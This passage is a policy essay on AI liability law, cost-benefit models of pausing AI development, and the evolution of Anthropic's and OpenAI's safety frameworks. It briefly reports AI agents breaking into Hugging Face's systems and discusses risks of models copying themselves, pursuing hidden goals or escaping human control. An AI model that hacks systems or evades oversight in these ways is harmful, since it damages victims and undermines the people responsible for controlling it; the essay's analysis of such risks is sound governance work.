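Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to show that a developer was careless, but must still show that its model caused the harm. Courts traditionally require this to be more than 50 per cent likely. If an attacker was equally likely to have used any of four companies' models, each company is 25 per cent likely to be responsible, so none has to pay. Shavell describes an alternative that courts have sometimes used, in which each company pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm, which here would be a quarter of the damages each.

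Courts also excuse defendants for freak accidents. Shavell's example is a dog that drinks nitroglycerin left at a mine, explodes and injures people nearby. A judge might find the first serious failure of a new kind of AI system just as strange. Logs would help victims with both problems, but developers may not keep them unless a statute requires it. Liability therefore works best alongside some of the disclosure rules that its supporters hope to avoid.

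Compulsory insurance spreads the cost of an accident and gives insurers a reason to inspect developers. A fair premium for the risk in the example would be about $1 billion plus the insurer's expenses. The developer could pay that, but no insurer could pay out $10 trillion. An insurer with $50 billion to lose is judgment-proof too. Its expected loss on that risk would be only $5 million, so it would have little reason to demand better safeguards.

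Shavell adds that compulsory insurance can make people less careful if insurers cannot see what precautions they take, because taking precautions then doesn't lower the premium. Insurers of AI developers would need access to unreleased models and enough expertise to judge them. For nuclear power, a comparable risk, the United States requires plant operators to carry insurance and caps the industry's total liability for an accident, but it also requires every operator to obtain a licence.

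Litigation is slow, too. In the three years that the Houston teachers waited for a ruling, a company releasing a new model every two months would release eighteen. Weil's proposal does not depend on every case finishing quickly, because developers could anticipate the awards and take care beforehand. That would be hard before the first large judgment, because nobody would know how courts would calculate damages. A distant payment also deters less. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a company would treat $100 billion due in six years as about $56 billion today, and a company that expected to fail before then could ignore it.

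Supporters of using tort law disagree about how much it can do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that it should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability addresses the main problem directly by charging developers for the risks they impose on others. His argument is strong for harms that courts can trace and companies can pay for. But his proposal for the disasters that worry him most depends on frequent warnings and on judges who can estimate the danger they indicate. Van der Merwe and his colleagues have the better case on those disasters, provided that governments can build a competent regulator.

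### American law in late 2026

Americans can already sue AI developers under ordinary tort law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, and treated the company's app as a product for those claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Both families could identify the product and its maker, as the Houston teachers could.

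Congress became more interested in liability after AI agents made by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face in July 2026. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley said that AI companies should pay for the damage their products do, like any other manufacturer. He also rejected the companies' request for an antitrust exemption that would let them work together. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity and wanted to discuss holding companies accountable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world".

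Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Both could face criminal charges, and Murphy said the heads of large AI companies would risk prison. State and federal attorneys general could also ask a court to block an operator or developer that committed or attempted a hacking offence.

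*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as seeking strict liability, but the bill requires some fault. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under it, though it is uncertain which safeguards would count as reasonable. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the senators that agents often work too fast for people to supervise them closely, so companies use other AI systems to supervise them. A court would have to decide whether that supervision was good enough. The bill's threat of prison addresses the judgment-proof problem more directly than its civil penalties do, but applies only to hacking.

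The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn made a broader proposal in March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), her discussion draft would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty when AI systems cause physical, financial or psychological harm, and would prevent companies from using contracts to avoid liability. On 7 October a House Democrat circulated another draft to make it easier to sue developers, as Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

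Some states are considering narrower rules, such as a New Jersey bill that would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable for injuries to users. Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 10 November. The bill's duty to prevent injury protects users, but most victims of a large cyberattack or an engineered disease would never have used the model involved.

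Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 30 November that new regulation should not exempt companies from civil liability, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. He also proposed mandatory testing and limits on the pace of development. None of these American bills would adopt Weil's combination of compulsory insurance and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

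### European law in late 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove that an AI company's fault had caused their loss. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after governments and the European Parliament failed to agree on it. National courts still decide negligence claims under their own countries' rules.

The European Union did revise its Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The new version expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Judges can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. These powers would have helped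 the Houston teachers' expert.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to their property and the destruction of personal data. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could excuse the developer of a frontier model that failed in an entirely new way. The directive does not provide for punitive damages or require developers to carry insurance.

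## What a delay would cost and what it would save

Under liability rules, the developer decides when a dangerous system is ready. Anyone who wants to overrule that decision with a pause or a limit on the pace of development has to show that waiting does more good than harm. Waiting could do harm because advanced AI might cure diseases and raise incomes, and people who die in the meantime would miss those benefits.

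Let *P* be the probability of a catastrophe if developers go ahead now, and *Q* the probability if they wait another year. Let *V* be the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy, and *B* the benefits that people forgo during the year. A simple rule is that the wait is worthwhile if (*P* − *Q*) × *V*, the expected loss it prevents, is greater than *B*.

Under this rule, a delay is justified only if it reduces the risk, however high that risk is. If the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent now and would still be 50 per cent in a year, waiting achieves nothing, and the choice is between building the system now and never building it. If the chance is 5 per cent and a year's work would reduce it to 1 per cent, waiting may well be worthwhile.

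### A year's deaths

Some 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose that successful AI would end nearly all deaths, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. If developers wait a year, 0.75 per cent of the people now alive will die before AI can save them. The wait therefore benefits the living only if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. (The exact threshold is slightly lower, because some of those who died waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

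Participants in the September 2023 forum debate would draw very different conclusions from this threshold. To justify the delay, a year of safety work would need to remove only about 4 per cent of the danger if the risk is 20 per cent, as Scott Alexander estimated, but between 38 and 75 per cent if the risk is 1 to 2 per cent, as Nora Belrose estimated. Anyone who thinks the risk is below 0.75 per cent should oppose the delay even if a year of safety work would eliminate the risk.

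The threshold is lower if AI's benefits are smaller. Suppose AI would add only twenty years to each life, and people now have forty years left on average. Each person who dies during a one-year delay would lose twenty years, while in a catastrophe everyone would lose sixty on average. The delay would then have to cut the risk of catastrophe by only 0.25 percentage points to save as many years of life as it loses.

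Counting future generations also lowers the threshold, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a year's delay would take almost nothing from them. If their interests count for nine times as much as those of everyone now alive, the threshold falls from 0.75 points to 0.075, assuming nothing else threatens humanity.

Other dangers, such as war and engineered diseases, also threaten humanity, and advanced AI might help prevent them. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these dangers against the risk from AI. If they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points, even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried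 that people who selfishly valued their own survival would accept more risk.

### How much risk growth is worth

Survival is harder to compare with wealth than with longer lives. The economist Charles Jones compares survival with wealth using the value people place on a year of life. Americans' choices imply a value of about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year.

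In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g*, but each year of using it carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. If a year of life is worth *v* years of consumption, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as *δ* × *v* is less than *g*. With growth of 10 per cent and *v* at 6, people should accept an annual risk of up to about 1.7 per cent, and never start using the AI if the risk is higher.

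Even at 1 per cent they should eventually stop, because life becomes more valuable as people grow richer. At that risk, they should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, then *v* = 6 + log *c*, and consumption must rise 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. That takes 40 years, over which the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. When *γ* is 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1, so *v* reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent. People should then stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent.

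Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble. Society either adopts AI and faces one chance of extinction, or never adopts it. The highest risk worth taking is 1 minus the ratio of expected welfare without AI to welfare with AI if all goes well. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. These are the results:

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
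|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or more, there is a limit to how much consumption can benefit anyone, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the gain is in years of life, which are also what extinction would take away. The case for accepting a large risk from AI therefore depends mostly on its potential to extend lives through medicine.

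Jones also tried giving more weight to the future. With *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not affect the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the highest acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because so many later generations would live longer. The second result is not an argument against a delay, because Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it. After a delay, later generations would still live longer.

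Jones calls his annual risks "completely made up" and leaves safety research out of both models. He acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk can still be reduced. Houlden (2024) extended the analysis to pauses in *'The AI Dilemma'*. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and the corrected results showed that pausing was worthwhile in some cases where the original results had not.

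### When to launch

Bostrom considers only people alive now, and begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that success would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, if *x* is below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

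He then lets people choose the date. Suppose the risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, while people die at a rate *m* before the launch and *n* after a successful one. If the launch comes after *t* years, the average person can expect to live for

(1 − *e*^(−*mt*))/*m* + *e*^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p* *e*^(−*rt*))/*n*

more years. The first term is the time people expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

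In the model, if the initial risk is 20 per cent and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If safety work halves the risk each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. For an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, it is 9.4 years. If safety work achieves nothing, the best choice is to launch immediately at a risk of 95 per cent and never to launch at 99 per cent. The best delay is usually longer for people who discount future years of life. A discount rate of 3 per cent lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years.

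These delays depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets it at a constant 2.5 per cent a year, because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. But only 0.75 per cent of people die each year, because most are young. His model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of waiting by a factor of about three. With 0.75 per cent in the same formula, the best delay in the eight-month case is more than eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

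The old and the sick have reason to prefer an earlier AI launch than the young do, because they are less likely to survive a delay. Bostrom argues that a government that gave extra weight to the interests of the worst off would launch sooner.

Bostrom also thinks the best time to pause is after someone has built a system capable enough to launch, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety work would progress fastest then, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, safety work would reduce the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and then 25 per cent a year for another year. If the risk was 20 per cent when the system was ready, the best pause would last about 1.3 years, until the end of both periods.

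People could use tests to decide when to end the pause. In Bostrom's version, a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of killing everyone, so a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass four tests in five. Even such weak tests help. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, they shorten the wait by two years and slightly raise the risk. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A company under pressure to release its model may not be, but an outside forum could make it wait.

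The mathematician Olle Häggström found this abhorrent, and in *Full speed ahead* he called Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI. That is fair for the years before a capable system exists, which Bostrom would often shorten, but it overlooks the pause he recommends afterwards. A reader on LessWrong objected more fundamentally to counting only people alive today. By the same reasoning, he wrote, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom told another critic in the same discussion that he would not call this standard the correct one, though it might form part of a fuller view.

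The objection greatly affects the numbers. In Bostrom's scenarios, people often launch AI when the chance of extinction is well above 10 per cent. That gamble makes sense only if people alive today stand to gain centuries of life and future generations count for little.

Bostrom does not recommend any policy. He warns that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, exempt the military and so shift the work there, or become permanent. A pause might also be impossible to enforce, or progress might leap ahead when it ended, and both possibilities reduce its expected value.

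### Learning while waiting

A delay can also give people time to learn how dangerous a technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can each keep an old technology or switch to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back.

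Suppose people think there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and that a coming disaster would have a 10 per cent chance of striking each year. The chance of a disaster in the first year is then 2 per cent. After ten years without a disaster, people can be more confident that none is coming. By Bayes' rule, the 20 per cent falls to about 8 per cent, and the chance of a disaster in the next year falls to about 0.8 per cent.

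An industry should switch when its gain for the year exceeds its expected loss. For example, switching might earn an industry $5 billion a year, but a disaster would cost it $1 trillion if it could not switch back, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it could not. At first the expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the industry should keep its old technology. After the ten years without a disaster, the expected loss is about $4 billion a year, so the industry should switch even if its gain is still $5 billion. Industries where a disaster would do less damage should switch earlier, so the economy as a whole adopts the technology gradually.

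In the model, faster improvement in a technology can, surprisingly, be a reason to adopt it more slowly if a disaster would do great damage. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so rapid improvement increases the potential harm. It also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices comparatively little.

Companies that bear only part of the damage they might cause adopt the technology too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a separate tax for each industry. If governments cannot set such taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough. Such a tax or ban would slow the use of AI in a hospital or a power grid, but would not stop anyone from training a larger model.

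The case for waiting also depends on people learning about the danger whether or not they use the technology, which the two economists assume for simplicity. Gans (2024) considered the opposite case, in which regulators learn about harms by watching people use AI. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and is easier to justify if people can reverse it. This supports Hoffman's advice to release products in steps, at least for harms like the Houston scores, which people could observe and correct. The same reasoning does not apply to a disaster that nobody would survive to learn from.

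### How much safety a delay would buy

These calculations all depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asked what a regulator could promise without knowing that rate. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The chance of losing control of AI during that time is 75 per cent, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

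The regulator wants to guarantee that the risk stays below about 1 per cent a month and that no advance arrives more than a year late. Without protection, the final model's risk would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it almost six times. If the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the speed Gan assumes. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both guarantees.

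Gan proposes that the laboratory spend up to a year on safety before advancing further. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the full-speed schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research. Even if safety research is only about 70 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory keeps both promises and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the company's services over five years.

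If a year's delay reduced the risk by 67 percentage points, that would be about ninety times the reduction needed for people alive today to benefit. But most of that reduction comes from the assumed starting risk and the assumed speed of safety research. If the starting risk were 2 per cent, no delay could reduce it by more than two percentage points.

Slower development reduces the total risk only if people use the extra time to make AI systems safer. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a new model from the danger of keeping an existing one in use. A laboratory that trains the same series of models more slowly faces the danger of training just as many times and the danger of use for longer.

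### The case against relying on risk estimates

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, they pointed out that insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes. Extinction caused by AI has never happened, and there is no accepted theory from which to calculate its probability, so the estimates are hunches. They argued that a government owes people better reasons than hunches for restricting what they may do.

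In a forecasting tournament, the typical AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the typical forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38 per cent. Under the rule for delay, people now living would gain at 3 per cent from a one-year delay that removed more than a quarter of the risk, but at 0.38 per cent they could not gain from any delay if AI would end most deaths.

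In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories took a generation or more to benefit fully from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals and banks will likewise need time to show that AI is reliable enough for important work. People will therefore have time to notice and respond to problems, and can keep control by limiting what they let AI systems do.

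Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI to a few licensed companies is a mistake, because it concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed if one of those companies fails. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, software makers can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their products before attackers exploit them, and governments can require companies to report incidents and protect employees who expose dangers. These measures are useful whether or not AI turns out to be very dangerous, so people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can all support them.

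Critics are right that estimates of the danger are guesses, but this weakens the case for speed as well as the case for delay. A government that lets companies go ahead is also guessing, either that the danger is small or that waiting would not reduce it. The benefits are just as uncertain. Bostrom's calculations depend mostly on the assumption that superintelligence would give people 1,400 years of life, for which no one has evidence.

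Slow adoption would also reduce the benefits lost by pausing training. If hospitals need ten years to make good use of the models they already have, they lose little by waiting an extra year for a more powerful one. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how technology spreads therefore weakens one of the main objections to a delay, though it also makes the danger seem less urgent.

The AI Futures Project answered them in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper said that doctors, lawyers and programmers had taken up chatbots quickly, often without waiting for their employers' approval. The group also expected the most dangerous acceleration to happen inside AI companies, where AI systems would help build their successors regardless of how slowly hospitals and banks changed.

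The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports each side. The agents belonged to OpenAI, so the harm did not depend on other businesses adopting them. But the damage was limited and repairable, as advocates of resilience predict. Resilience is a much weaker answer to AI systems that could prevent people from regaining control, because a society must survive a disaster to recover from it.

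In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of their opponents. The two sides agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but still disagreed about whether it would. Both supported more transparency and auditing of AI companies, and a government able to follow what those companies were doing. The value of a delay depends most on whether safety research is keeping up with the systems it is meant to protect against. These measures could show whether it is, though they would not settle how likely a catastrophe is.

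## Anthropic's written promise to stop, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy promising to stop training a model if dangerous abilities appeared before the company had safeguards against them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026.

### How the policy worked in 2023

Anthropic (2023) wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to prevent catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A program that could only play chess would be ASL-1. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was ASL-2.

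A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without help. Anthropic counted any ability that someone could add for less than 1 per cent of the cost of training, because anyone who stole the model could add it too.

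Each level came with safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model any further, Anthropic had to protect it well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal it. Anthropic could release the model only if leading experts spent dozens of hours on each subject trying to get dangerous help from it and failed.

The promise to stop worked like this:

1. Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computation.
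2. If the tests gave a warning and the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and continue.
3. If the security was not ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the tests had been too cautious. If they had, it would write new ones, update the policy and continue.
4. If the warning was sound, training would not resume until the security was in place.
5. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock away its weights and consider deleting them.

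Anthropic aimed to set the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if the danger began at 600 units, the tests would first give a warning at 100. If Anthropic tested the model at 99 units and saw no warning, it would test again at 396, still short of 600.

This was much more precise than the open letter of March 2023, which had no test for ending its pause. Under the policy, other companies' dangerous models would not excuse Anthropic's own, and Anthropic would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

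But Anthropic ran the tests, interpreted the results and decided when its safeguards were good enough. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported to the board every quarter. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Nobody outside the company could block a change. Anthropic also had not written the rules for ASL-4 yet. It had promised only to define that level before it trained an ASL-3 model.

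### Two years of revisions

In October 2024, Anthropic repeated its promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) but loosened the rules around it. Staff would now argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. The interval between full rounds of testing grew from three months to six. Early signs of self-replication now triggered more testing instead of the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify them.

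In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI describe how the exception for emergencies also grew. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The 2023 policy had allowed that justification only in the most extreme case.

At the same time, Anthropic admitted that it had broken some of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one subject to provide the sixfold margin. Anthropic itself found these lapses and judged that they posed minimal risk.

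To meet the policy's ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers about biological and chemical weapons. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025. That same month, in what it called a minor revision, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold. It conceded that this was getting harder to rule out, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's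 risks anyway. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and removed the threshold.

### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In it, Anthropic no longer promised to stop whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It divided its old commitments into two groups. The first were measures it would take regardless of what other companies did, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections. The second were stricter measures that it recommended to the whole industry but would not adopt alone.

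Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Second, governments had become more interested in growth and competition than in safety. Third, a company might not be able to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable national hacking agencies was not currently possible, and would probably need help from the national security services.

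Anthropic's first reason is a good reason to distrust a company's tests, but it is a poor argument for removing the consequences, because an independent referee can apply a rule that is hard to apply. The other two reasons are stronger, because a referee could not create a safeguard that is impossible to build or make a rival stop.

In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to publishing a list of safety goals, which it called a roadmap, and a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case in a series of claims, such as that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and lists the limitations of its analysis. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to publish far less. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling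 Officer decide whether the risk is acceptable. The board and the trust must also approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic chooses the reviewers. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve its choice and request further reviews, and clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit.

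### Why neither of two companies stops

Anthropic mainly argued that it could not sensibly stop alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Suppose two companies, A and B, would each make $6 billion if both paused. A company that continues takes $3 billion of business from the other. It also creates a risk of disaster that costs each of them $2 billion on average. If both continue, the business they take from each other cancels out, but each bears the cost of both risks. The table gives A's payoff first, in billions of dollars.

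| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **A continues** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B pauses, company A makes $7 billion by continuing and $6 billion by pausing. If B continues, A makes $2 billion by continuing and $1 billion by pausing. Each company therefore makes $1 billion more by continuing, whatever the other does. So both continue and make $2 billion each, when they could have made $6 billion each if both had paused. A written promise to pause makes no difference unless breaking it would cost a company more than $1 billion in lost trust.

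A large enough penalty changes the result, and better verification allows the penalty to be smaller. A regulator that always caught companies breaking an agreed pause would have to fine them more than $1 billion. If it caught only one in ten, the fine would have to be more than $10 billion.

Verification can also work without a regulator if the companies face the same choice every month and neither knows when the pause will end. Each can promise to pause for as long as the other does. A company that cheats gains $1 billion for every month it goes undetected, but loses $4 billion for every month afterwards in which neither company pauses. If its rival finds out after one month, the cheat is worse off by the end of the second, though cheating may well be profitable if it goes undetected for years.

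A secure lead can make pausing alone worthwhile. Suppose A is so far ahead that B could not win A's customers during a pause, and A would gain no more of B's customers by continuing. The $3 billion then no longer affects A's choice, and continuing only adds $2 billion of risk, so A should pause even if B does not.

Version 3.0 contains two promises to delay that resemble these exceptions. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will also hold back its model until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither condition is easy to meet. Leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals' safeguards.

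The table describes companies that care about money, including what a disaster would cost them, but Anthropic's stated argument was about safety. It wrote that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. A company that believed this would keep developing AI even if it didn't care about profit. But every developer can conveniently believe that it is the careful one.

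Williams and Freund also pointed out that if Anthropic had stopped because it thought its own model too dangerous, governments and competitors might have taken the danger more seriously. The table leaves out this possibility because it treats B's choice as independent of A's. The company would not have the same effect by reporting unacceptable risk and carrying on.

### Whether the promise was binding

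Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. One critic replied in a comment on the LessWrong copy that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them.

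The phrase comes from the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This worked because the crew had orders not to untie him, however much he begged, whereas Anthropic's board could release the company from its promise whenever it chose.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund, who had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also saw that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to hide bad news, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force an expensive halt. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse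 to weaken their own commitments.

### How other companies' promises compare

Those commitments were already weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, measures them, reduces them, and decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

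Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to commit to pausing development or deployment if they could not bring their safeguards up to the required standard. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which left them free not to, and it was unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it. Several companies also judged their risks relative to those of competitors, so they could all lower their standards together. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept.

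The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They also involve some subjective judgement. But they show that a good score guarantees little, since Anthropic had the best one two months before it dropped its promise.

OpenAI adopted its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, within a few months of Anthropic's. It rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised to stop developing such a model further until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

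On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The released version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the model's full abilities for a small group of testers.

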